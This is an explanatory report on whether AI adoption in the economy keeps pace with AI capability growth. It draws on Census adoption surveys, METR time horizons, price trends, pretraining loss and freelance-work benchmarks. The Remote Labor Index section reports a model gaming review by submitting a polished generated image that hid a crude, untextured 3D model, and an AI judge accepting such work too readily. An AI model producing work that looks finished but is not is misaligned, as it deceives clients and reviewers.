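# How fast AI spreads into economic production compared with how fast its capabilities grow

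## The steps between a capable AI system and higher output

AI systems gain new abilities within months, but firms, industries and whole economies have usually taken much longer to put a new technology to work. Economists are trying to find out whether AI will follow the same pattern. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's AI system, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's own software in May 2026. Google's *Cloud Next ‘26* (2026) puts the AI-generated share of that company's new code at 75%. Yet only 19.8% of US firms that spring reported using AI in any part of their business over the previous two weeks, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). By 1 November the rate had reached 25.0%, according to the running table of Census figures in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two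 weeks* (2026).

A code share measures how much of one kind of work AI does inside a company that builds AI, while the Census rate measures how many firms used AI in the past two weeks. The Census rate gives a bakery with four staff the same weight as a national bank, and a firm that tried a chatbot once the same weight as one that runs half its operations on AI. Neither figure shows whether anyone produces more. Judging whether the use of AI keeps pace with its capabilities requires examining the steps between a capable system and higher output.

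### From capability to the productivity statistics

The steps are capability, access, first use, intensity of use, faster tasks, more finished output and higher measured productivity. For an insurer whose clerks write to customers about their claims, a model has the capability if it can draft an accurate letter from a claim file, whether or not anyone uses it for that. The insurer has access once it can buy the model in a form that its lawyers and security staff accept. First use comes when a clerk drafts a letter with it, and intensity grows as more clerks use it for more of their letters. Drafting then takes less time, the insurer may settle more claims with the same staff, and eventually government statisticians may record more output per hour worked in insurance.

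The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out a similar sequence in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they later called it a "long causal chain" with four stages: models, products, user learning, and changes in organisations and law. They expect limits on the speed of every stage. A briefing from Brookings (2026), a US think tank, also distinguishes model capability from productivity in particular tasks and across an economy, because discussions of AI tend to conflate them.

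Access can trail capability because a model must first be made into a product. Somebody has to connect it to the claim files, restrict what it can see and test it on difficult cases. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that mistakes that are harmless in a test can be harmful in use, and that regulators add their own checks where safety is at stake, as with medical devices. Some of the capability may never be used. If the model makes one serious mistake in twenty letters, the insurer may let it write only the simplest ones.

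Access does not guarantee use either. Brookings lists cost, missing skills and the difficulty of finding a use among the obstacles for firms. After a firm first tries AI, its workers still have to change their habits and learn where the tool fails. Much of the knowledge of how a firm works exists only in its employees' heads. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect that each industry, and sometimes each organisation, will have to go through its own trial and error.

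Heavier use speeds up a task only if the time saved exceeds the time people spend instructing the system, checking its work and repairing it. A short or unusual letter can take longer with AI than without it. A faster task adds finished output only as far as the rest of the process can keep up. Suppose the insurer spends ten staff hours on a typical claim, four on letters and six on inspecting the damage, deciding and paying. If AI halves the writing time, the claim takes eight hours, and the same staff can settle 25% more claims. If the writing takes no time, the claim still takes six hours, so they can settle at most 67% more. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and Anthropic applies it to whole organisations, where the parts that have not sped up, called bottlenecks, limit the overall pace.

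The statistics can also lag. When a firm adopts AI, it first spends money and working hours on training, data and reorganisation. Those hours count as costs immediately, but much of what workers build in that time does not count as output. Measured productivity can therefore dip before it rises, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve. Brookings also warns that part of the benefit from AI may appear late in the national accounts, or not at all, because of how those accounts treat AI software and services.

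This sequence is a simplification. Clerks' complaints lead the developer to fix the product, the better product attracts more users, and a firm may repeat this cycle many times.

### Terms for use and productivity

Everyday speech blurs several quantities that studies of AI need to keep apart.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption rate | The share of firms or workers that report using AI at all in a stated period | 20 of 100 firms used AI in the past two weeks: 20% |
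| Intensity of use | How much an adopter uses AI, in hours, tasks, business functions, volume or spending | One firm uses AI for an hour a week, another all day in five departments; both are adopters |
| Diffusion | The spread of a technology across firms, and across the tasks inside each firm | AI moves from one insurer to most insurers, and within each from letters to fraud checks |
| Labour productivity | Output per hour worked | Staff settle 110 claims in the hours that once yielded 100: a rise of 10% |
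| Total factor productivity | Output relative to all measured inputs, including labour and capital | Output rises 10%, but extra computers account for 6 points of that: a rise of about 4% |

Labour productivity can grow much faster than total factor productivity during an investment boom. If the insurer's hours stay the same while its stock of equipment grows by 20%, and equipment makes up 30% of its costs, the added equipment alone raises output by about 6% (0.3 × 20%). Labour productivity includes this 6%, while total factor productivity excludes it and so comes closer to measuring whether the firm has found a better way of working.

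Diffusion also happens at several levels. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper from the Census Bureau, distinguishes a firm's overall use of AI, its use in each business function and its workers' use in particular tasks. An adoption rate covers only whether a firm uses AI at all, so it can stop rising while use inside firms deepens quickly, or rise while most new adopters hardly use AI.

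### Late gains and smaller gains

An obstacle at any step may delay the full gain in output, or it may permanently reduce the gain. The difference matters a great deal for forecasts of AI's effect.

Economists often draw the spread of a technology as an S-shaped curve: slow at first, then fast, then slow again as the remaining holdouts adopt. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, give the traditional formula. If Y is the share of potential users that have adopted by time t, then

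Y = K / (1 + e^(−(a + bt)))

Here K is the share that adopts in the long run, b is the speed of the spread, and a sets the curve's position in time. A pure delay changes only a, which shifts the same curve some years later. A loss in size lowers K, so waiting does not make up for it.

In the early years, it is very hard to tell whether adoption is delayed or has a lower ceiling, so treating a low adoption rate as only a delay involves an assumption about the ceiling. While adoption is low, the curve is close to exponential, and halving the ceiling K has the same effect on the figures as a delay of (ln 2)/b, where b is the growth rate. If b is 0.5 a year, the delay is about 17 months. An industry heading for 40% adoption can therefore look for some time like one heading for 80% that started 17 months later.

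The formula covers only the number of adopters, not how much they use the technology. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) compares countries on measures such as telephone lines relative to national income, and splits the differences between their curves into two parts. A horizontal shift means the technology arrived later, and a vertical shift means the country used less of it once it had arrived. A country or firm can therefore catch up with others in how early it adopts a technology and still use less of it.

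Researchers disagree about whether better AI will remove the obstacles by itself. Narayanan and Kapoor think it mostly will not, because many of the limits lie in organisations, law and human learning. For software, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) leave the question open in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, because future models may write code that needs less review or take over later stages of the work. The answer probably differs from step to step. A better model could save the insurer hours of checking, but it would not inspect a flooded cellar or change a licensing rule.

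### How developers make software

Much of the evidence on faster tasks and finished output comes from software development, and it counts units that are unfamiliar to most people outside the field. Suppose a team wants to add a currency converter to a shopping app. A developer writes the code as plain-text files on a branch, which is a separate line of work that leaves the shared version unchanged. From time to time, the developer records a set of related changes, called a commit, with a short description. Developers can reverse a commit if something goes wrong.

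Once the converter works, the developer opens a pull request, a proposal to add the changes to the shared codebase. Colleagues review the code, ask for corrections and, when they are satisfied, merge it into the main version. Later the team packages the app as a release, with a version number and a list of changes, and makes it available to users.

Demirer and colleagues treat this process as a hierarchy of six stages, which starts with single lines of code and climbs through files, commits, pull requests and whole projects to the release. Every stage combines material from the stage below with fresh effort, such as review, coordination and decisions about design. Suppose that AI multiplies the output of one stage by A, while the human effort at the next stage stays the same. In their model, output at the next stage then grows by a factor of

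[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The number θ, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly a stage depends on material from the stage below. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another; when it is near zero, both are needed. If θ and σ are both 0.5, round numbers chosen only for illustration, ten times as much code multiplies the next stage's output by 1.8 and the output of the stage after that by 1.3. Unlimited code would only double the next stage's output. If σ is 1 or more, there is no such limit, because extra code can make up for missing review.

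The formula holds human effort fixed, which Demirer and colleagues acknowledge is a significant simplification. A developer who spends less time typing can spend more time reviewing, which would recover some of the lost gain. The formula can also overstate the gain. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, build a model in which AI changes the quality of code as well as the quantity. If AI-written code needs more correction, reviewers must spend longer on each pull request while also receiving more of them.

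### Three generations of coding tools

The model implies that a tool used late in the process increases releases more than an equally strong tool used early, because fewer stages remain to reduce the gain. Coding tools have moved toward the later stages.

Autocomplete, the first generation of AI coding tools, suggests the next piece of code as a developer types. The code-hosting platform GitHub launched the first widely adopted tool of this kind, GitHub Copilot, in June 2022. Autocomplete speeds up writing code but leaves every later stage to people. Developers also began asking chatbots for help and copying the answers into their files, but Demirer and colleagues do not treat chatbots as a separate generation.

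In early 2025 companies began to offer coding agents, AI systems that write, run and edit code. With one kind, which Demirer and colleagues call sync (synchronous) agents, the developer describes a task and watches while the agent searches the codebase, changes several files, runs tests and tries again. The developer approves the changes and remains responsible for adding them to the project.

Asynchronous agents work alone. In May 2025 GitHub introduced one that takes on a task as a human colleague would. It starts up on a remote computer, finds the relevant code, edits and tests it, and submits a pull request for the developer to review. Some tools, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, can work either alone or interactively, depending on how large a task the developer hands over and how closely they watch.

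Demirer and colleagues describe agents that work alone as taking work as far as the pull request, while people still carry projects through to release. That boundary is also moving, since an automated Claude reviewer at Anthropic already reads proposed changes before they merge.

### Why researchers study software first

Developers took up generative AI early and have since used several generations of tools, so researchers can compare weak tools with strong ones in the same occupation. Code also suits language models because it has a strict structure and models can learn from the vast amounts of it that developers have published. Software attracts researchers mainly because platforms such as GitHub log each commit, pull request and release with a date and an author. Few law firms or hospitals keep comparable records, and almost none would publish them.

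Software may be a poor guide to the rest of the economy because developers can test code in seconds and undo a bad commit, whereas a nurse or a bridge engineer often cannot reverse a mistake. Demirer and colleagues warn that software is by far the most advanced application of generative AI and that their estimates may not apply to other fields. Their data also exclude most of the software that companies write for internal use.

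Other sectors probably adopt AI more slowly than software does, but the share of a gain that reaches the finished product could be larger or smaller than in software, depending on how many stages the work must pass through. A freelance translator who sends the text straight to the client has far fewer stages than a developer whose code must pass review and wait for a release, while a drug company has many more, including years of clinical trials.

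## Choosing a measure of capability growth

The claim that AI improves faster than firms adopt it has no definite meaning without a specified measure of capability. The Census Bureau's adoption rate is a percentage of firms, while the usual measures of capability are expressed in hours of work, dollars or index points. Their growth rates are not directly comparable either, because an adoption rate of 25% can at most quadruple, while the length of task a model can handle has no such ceiling.

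Capability has no natural unit either. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI has equal intervals, as the Celsius scale does. Test scores can usually show which of two models is better, but not by how much. The answer to whether progress has sped up also depends on the measure. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, examined four measures and found no acceleration in one, which it had built from a coding test called WeirdML. That test gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch suspects that developers have not trained their models for such conditions.

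### How long a task a model can complete

The best-known measure is the time horizon: the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR uses more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them it pays skilled professionals to do the work and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve to the results, which in simplified form is

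P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here P is the chance that the model succeeds at a task that takes a person time t, h is the time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half. The horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, so a model with a two-hour horizon does not need two hours to do a two-hour task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents typically work several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

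Anthropic illustrates the growth with three of its own models. Claude Opus 3 could complete tasks of about 4 minutes in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 tasks of about an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 tasks of 12 hours a year after that. Task length grew about 22-fold in the first year, doubling every 2.7 months, and eightfold in the second, doubling every four months.

Progress may not have slowed between the two years. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The first year's models still had most of that easier range to cover.

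The figures for single models are also very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon. Those limits would put the last year's doubling time anywhere between 2.2 and 6.6 months. A trend fitted to many models is less uncertain. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR's fit since 2023 gives a doubling time of 129 days, with an interval of 104 to 158 days, or about sevenfold growth a year. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the treatment of the human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, though the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Researchers therefore know how fast the horizons are growing better than how long they are, but a firm deciding which tasks to hand over needs to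 know their length.

In May 2026 METR reported that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks that take people at least 16 hours, and warned that its task set could not reliably measure performance on longer ones. The set contained few very long tasks, and for many of those METR had estimated the human time instead of measuring it. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) presented METR's results from an enlarged set with much longer and more open-ended tasks.

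Other tests have saturated faster, meaning that models now score close to 100% on them. Scores on SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real bugs in open-source software, rose from the low single digits to saturation in two years. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath and 99.9% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3. Stanford HAI (2026) finds that tests meant to last for years now saturate in months. Once a model scores 98%, its successor can gain only two more points, however much more capable it is. A chart of that score alongside adoption would show adoption catching up with capability, because capability would appear to have stopped growing.

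### The price of a fixed level of performance

A second approach tracks the price of reaching a fixed test score. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that this price was falling 13-fold a year. At that rate, computing work that costs a dollar today will cost about 8 cents next year and less than one cent the year after.

Estimates vary with the test and the score. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that prices fall by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, and cites earlier estimates that range from about 3 to 1,000. The measure also ignores new abilities, since it tracks old ones as they become cheaper. This can be an advantage for studying adoption, because many firms need a model that is good enough and affordable more than they need the best one. Some also want to keep their data on their own machines. Epoch AI found that the best open models that run on a single consumer graphics card trail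 the leading models by a year or less.

A falling price matters much less where people check the output. Suppose the insurer pays 50 cents for an AI-drafted letter, and a clerk spends five minutes checking it at $30 an hour, which costs $2.50. If the price of the draft falls 13-fold, the total cost of the checked letter falls by only 15%, from $3.00 to about $2.54.

### Pretraining loss

In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge body of writing. Developers measure how well it predicts text it has not seen by its loss, and a lower loss is better. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 4 is as unsure as if it had to pick from four equally likely continuations.

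In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued for perplexity as a shared measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He published results for the company's models since GPT-3.5, tested on OpenAI code they had not seen. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results for 13 of those models. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, the probability that a model gives to the correct text grew by about 2% a year before February 2026 and by about 17% a year afterward.

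It is unclear whether that pace will last. A commenter on the forum LessWrong (gw 2026, *gw's Shortform*) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then applied the accumulated research all at once. If so, the rapid growth would be a one-off catch-up.

Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful at work. It does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn, among other things, to write code and solve science problems (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149 (Lorica 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*).

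An index of many tests does pick up the effects of later training. According to Epoch AI, the frontier of the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, while models without such reasoning gained 6 points a year. Indices and loss can show very different rates of progress over the same months. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's study of Anthropic found progress on the index had roughly doubled in speed since October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. OpenAI's progress on loss sped up sevenfold. The two figures come from different companies, but they differ enough that they would lead to quite different forecasts.

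### Tests built from paid work

Some tests use work that clients and employers pay for. In OpenAI's GDPval, models produce documents that professionals produce in their jobs, and experienced people from the same occupation compare the results with a professional's version. By early 2026, headlines reported that GPT-5.2 matched human experts on GDPval. gu-log's *An Epoch AI Researcher Tested It* (2026) contrasts those headlines with a trial by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who gave leading models three tasks from his own work, each 30 to 60 minutes of work, and found that they fell well short.

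The Remote Labor Index sets a harder standard. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected finished freelance projects, including architectural plans, animated advertisements, data analysis and web apps. A model gets the client's brief and files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. When the index was released in October 2025, the best agent reached 2.5% (Jones, 2025, *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*). In under eight months, Anthropic's Fable 5 raised the best rate to 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%.

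The success rate rose sixfold, while the failure rate fell only from 97.5% to 84.2%. Part of the rise may come from the test setup. The newer models had better software around them, including a second agent that criticised each draft, and Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others.

Models that nearly max out self-contained tests can do badly on such projects, partly because the grading is stricter. A self-contained coding test typically passes any answer that satisfies an automatic check, whereas a client looks at the whole product. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), human maintainers rejected half of the code changes that had passed SWE-bench because of poor quality or broken conventions. For one freelance project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its 3D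 model was crude and untextured, and a judge had to open the model to notice. When the Center for AI Safety used an AI agent as the judge, the agent accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times the share that human judges accepted.

METR's tasks are also better defined and more self-contained than most jobs. They come with complete instructions and a clear criterion for success, and they require no knowledge of the client, colleagues or existing code. METR compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, and someone who already knows the project might need much less time.

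Developers can also use automatic grading to train models. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, so tests made of checkable tasks concentrate on the work where models improve fastest. METR included tasks that call for judgement in its November update. In one, models designed new evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful, as reported in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

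Longer tasks are not always harder for AI models. On the Remote Labor Index, success does not fall as projects get longer, so the time-horizon curve fits the results poorly. Models can produce in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but still fail to transcribe a short piece of music.

Tests inside companies give similar results. In November 2026, Kelly Hong of Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from the organisation's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which led Epoch's own index. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs OpenAI's models.

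### Reliability over a whole job

A model that succeeds half the time can be very useful to a programmer who runs the tests and tries again, but a business may need 99% of its payroll payments to be right. Longer jobs require each step to be more reliable. If a job has ten steps that each succeed independently with probability p, and one failure spoils the result, the whole job succeeds with probability p^10.

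| Reliability of each step | Chance that all ten steps succeed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 99% |

Raising a model's success rate per step from 90% to 99% increases the share of ten-step jobs it finishes from about a third to nine tenths, even though the gain looks small on a chart of test scores. To finish 99% of those jobs, the model can fail only about one step in a thousand.

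The calculation assumes that failures are independent, which is often wrong. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If a model with 90% reliability per step gets every step right in 90% of jobs and every step wrong in the others, it finishes 90% of jobs, compared with 35% if failures are independent. A firm that learns which jobs the model fails can give those to its staff. Even if failures are independent, a clerk who catches and repairs half of the errors raises reliability per step from 90% to 95% and the share of finished jobs from 35% to 60%.

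The time-horizon curve shows how much a stricter reliability standard shortens the tasks a firm can delegate. If a model's 50% horizon is 12 hours and b is set to 1 for simplicity, the model succeeds 80% of the time on 3-hour tasks, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about 7 minutes. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

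Data from real work suggest an even sharper drop. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about their internal tasks. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons for the same models are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's figures imply that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon is about 12 minutes, although its agents complete nearly half of the research tasks that take two to four hours. The ratios are rough because Naam converts index scores into horizons instead of using METR's direct measurements, and because some of the internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone.

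### Matching the measure to the use

The capability measure should match the use whose spread is under study. It should cover the same kind of work, apply the user's standard of quality, and start from the date the user could buy the model.

The starting date for the diffusion lag matters because the strongest models are often not for sale. Anthropic's employees had access to Claude Mythos Preview before its release, and OpenAI's published loss figures include an internal model, which Cotra and Denain left out of their trend. If researchers measure the lag from the day such a model first works in a laboratory, they include the developer's delay in releasing it.

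| Use under study | Suitable measure of capability |
|---|---|
| Coding agents in software teams | Time horizon at 80% success or more, on tasks that human reviewers grade |
| Routine work in large volumes, such as sorting claims | Price per acceptable result, including the cost of checking |
| Freelance design, video or architecture | Automation rate on the Remote Labor Index |
| Work in which errors are expensive, such as payroll | Share of whole jobs finished without an error |

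The table omits pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts unseen text. It helps developers forecast how strong a new model will be, but firms don't buy those predictions. For the insurer's letters, a good measure would be the share of drafts that clerks can send unchanged, tracked from the date the insurer could first buy the model. A researcher could then compare the dates when that share passed 80%, 95% and 99% with the dates when insurers adopted the tool.

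## Counting the firms and workers that use AI

Estimates of AI use depend on whom a survey asks, what it counts as use, what period it covers, and how it weights the answers. These choices can change the result more than years of real growth. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a note for the Federal Reserve, compares three surveys of US adoption in late 2025. They found that 18% of firms had adopted AI, 41% of workers used it, and 78% of the workforce had an employer that had adopted it.

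### Whom the Census Bureau asks

The 18% comes from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which covers businesses with employees in every industry except farming. The Bureau divides a sample of about 1.2 million businesses into six panels. It surveys one panel of about 200,000 every two weeks, so each business gets the questions every 12 weeks for a year. About 20,000 businesses answer in a typical round.

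One person answers for the whole firm. Whoever fills in the form at a national bank may not know whether anyone there uses AI, as the owner of a four-person bakery would. In the last four surveys of 2025, Allen notes, 10% to 11% of respondents said they did not know. The Bureau keeps these firms in the total, which lowers the adoption rate slightly. According to Kent Applied, 27.6% of health care and social assistance businesses said yes and 63.0% said no in the survey covering the two weeks to 4 October 2026. If the Bureau counted only definite answers, the rate would be 30.5%.

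About nine in ten firms do not answer the survey, and their use of AI is a larger source of uncertainty. The Bureau collected about 117,000 responses between November 2025 and February 2026, enough to make random sampling error tiny at the national level. But a large sample does not correct for differences between firms that answer and firms that don't. Suppose 18% of the firms that answer use AI. If 15% of the other firms use it, the true rate is 15.3%, and if 25% of them do, it is 24.3%. Statisticians can adjust for differences in size and industry, but not easily for any tendency of technology enthusiasts to answer online surveys more often.

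The survey asks about the past two weeks. People remember a short period more accurately, but asking about one misses occasional users. A firm that uses AI on one random day a month has slightly less than an even chance of counting as a user in any given survey. An accountant who uses it only for tax returns may count as a user in March but not in August.

### Three wordings of one question

In September 2023, the Bureau began asking businesses whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services". It chose this narrow wording to capture significant use and leave out simple tasks such as drafting emails. An insurer that used a chatbot only to write advertisements should have answered no. An insurer whose clerks drafted claim letters with AI would have had to decide whether a letter is part of the service.

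In November 2025 the Bureau changed the phrase to "in any of its business functions", which covers marketing, accounting, recruitment and everything else a firm does. Reported adoption rose from about 10% to 17.3%.

The question changed again in October 2026, after an executive order on the government's terminology. Willison (2026) reports in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that the survey now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note in brackets that this is the new name for AI. The examples in the question also changed from technologies, such as machine learning and voice recognition, to mostly uses, such as marketing, coding and forecasting.

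| Wording | First reading | Last or latest reading |
|---|---|---|
| AI in producing goods or services | 3.7% (September 2023) | 10% (autumn 2025) |
| AI in any business function | 17.3% (two weeks to 16 November 2025) | 24.6% (two weeks to 4 October 2026) |
| "Super Intelligence" in any business function | 24.2% (two weeks to 18 October 2026) | 25.0% (two weeks to 1 November 2026) |

Firms' use of AI can hardly have changed so much in the few weeks around November 2025, so nearly all of that jump must come from the change in wording. A chart that joins the readings into one line shows adoption growing almost sevenfold in three years, from 3.7% to 25.0%. Adoption grew 2.7-fold under the first wording and 1.4-fold under the second, and multiplying the two gives total growth of just under fourfold. This lower figure assumes that use in production and use in any function grow at the same rate.

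The change affected industries very differently, so multiplying the old series by a fixed number would not repair the break either. Based on Allen's figures, the rate in manufacturing went from about 4.7% to 12.2%, a rise of 159%. In professional services, which include law, accounting and consulting, it went from about 23% to 33%, a rise of 47%. The rise was apparently larger in manufacturing because manufacturers had many AI users in the office and few on the production line.

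The second rewording has had no such visible effect so far. The national rate fell by 0.4 points and then rose by 0.8, which is within the survey's normal variation. In health care and social assistance the rate fell from 27.6% to 24.6%, but it had risen by nearly as much two weeks earlier. It will take several more surveys to tell whether the unfamiliar term puts some firms off.

Short-run changes can also mislead, even when the wording stays the same. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart that appeared to show AI adoption falling among large firms. In Willison's version of the data, adoption among firms with 250 or more employees peaked at around 14% that July and then fell to about 12%. Under the wider wording, the rate for these firms then rose from around 30% in February 2026 to around 40% in October. The national rate also fluctuates. It was 18.9% in late January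 2026 and 17.5% two weeks later.

Measured over several months at a time, growth seems to have picked up during 2026. The national rate rose by 2.5 percentage points in the 22 weeks to 19 April and by 4.8 points in the next 24 weeks. Under the old wording, it rose by 3.9 points in the year to September 2025, but that increase started from a much lower base and covered a narrower kind of use.

The U.S. Census Bureau dates each reading by when it collected the answers, while Kent Applied dates it by the end of the two-week period the firms were asked to describe, which is two weeks earlier. The Bureau's 19.8% for 3 May 2026 therefore appears in Kent Applied's table under 19 April.

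### Weighting by firms or by employment

An employment-weighted rate counts each firm in proportion to its number of workers, unlike the headline Census rate. For example, if 15% of an economy's 90 small firms (10 workers each) and 45% of its 10 large firms (200 workers each) use AI, the rate is 18% when every firm counts equally and about 36% when firms are weighted by employment.

| | Firms | Firms using AI | Workers | Workers in firms using AI |
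|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small firms | 90 | 13.5 | 900 | 135 |
| Large firms | 10 | 4.5 | 2,000 | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 18 (18%) | 2,900 | 1,035 (about 36%) |

The same answers give an adoption rate of 18% when counting firms and 36% when counting workers, because the large firms make up a tenth of the firms but employ more than two thirds of the workers. In the real US economy, employment is even more concentrated in large firms. The table below combines Allen's figures on firms and employment with the adoption rates in Willison's chart, which are averages of six surveys up to 4 October 2026.

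| Employees | Share of US firms | Share of employment | Firms using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 95% | 26.6% | 21–24% |
| 50–99 | 2.6% | 7.6% | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 1.5% | 9.7% | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 40.7% |

Weighting these adoption rates by employment gives about 34%. That is probably too low, because the top size class groups firms with 250 workers with firms that have 100,000, and the biggest employers tend to adopt most. But the smallest firms, those with one to four workers, have an adoption rate of 23.3%, slightly higher than firms with five to nineteen.

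The employment-weighted rate is the share of workers whose employer uses AI, but it is easy to misread as the share who use AI themselves. In the example, the rate is 36%. If only a third of the staff in the firms that use AI use it themselves, the share of workers who use AI is 12%.

### What adopting firms report

From November 2025 to February 2026, the Bureau added a supplement with a longer set of questions about where firms use AI and what has changed as a result. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* analyses the answers and finds that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function, or 32% when weighted by employment. It also finds that 22% of firms expected to use AI within six months.

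Use was much more common in large firms and in industries that depend on specialised knowledge. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, 50% to 60% used AI, or 60% to 70% when firms are weighted by employment. Across firms of all sizes, the Bureau's regular survey in early May 2026 showed that 39.7% of firms in information, 33.9% in finance and insurance and around 14% in retail used AI. A poster presenting *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* shows rates of 51% to 54% for information, professional services and finance. It does not state the weights, but the rates are probably weighted by employment because they are far above the firm-weighted rates.

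Most adopters use AI in only a few business functions. Of the 15 functions the supplement asked about, 57% of adopters used AI in three or fewer. The most common were sales and marketing (52% of adopters), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%). Production, distribution and sourcing were among the least common, which helps explain why so few firms had reported using AI when asked about producing goods or services.

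Few firms had reorganised around AI. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports from the same supplement that 64% of adopters had changed nothing in their business to use it. About 15% had trained existing staff, another 15% had built new workflows, and just over 1% had hired anyone with AI skills.

The supplement also asked whether workers used AI for their own tasks. They did in 23% of firms, or 41% weighted by employment. Only 18% of firms reported using AI in a business function, so in at least 5% of firms, workers used AI although the firm reported no use in any function. The true share is higher because some firms use AI in a function even though no worker uses it for a task. For example, an online shop might run software that screens payments for fraud while none of its staff uses a chatbot. The study concludes that AI spreads from both the top down and the bottom up.

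Workers use generative AI mostly for ordinary office work. Of the firms whose workers use it, 85% named writing or editing, 50% searching for information or technical help, and 47% analysing documents. Tabarrok puts coding at 13%, which shows how unusual the software industry is. About two thirds of firms used generative AI for three tasks or fewer.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that 66% of users use AI only to augment tasks, meaning it helps with work an employee still does. Jarmin (2026), in *The Double Whammy of AI for Official Statistics*, puts the share of firms that use AI to replace tasks at about one in four, while Tabarrok reports that AI had taken over a task in 10% of adopting firms and supplemented an employee's work in 44%. These figures are consistent if the first two sources exclude adopters that saw no effect on tasks, which would then make up about half of all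 adopters. In that case, the share of all adopters that use AI only to augment tasks would be closer to a third than two thirds.

Of the firms where AI replaces tasks, 71% said it replaces a small number. The share that said a large number rose from 2.4% to 7.1% in the two years since the Bureau's first supplement.

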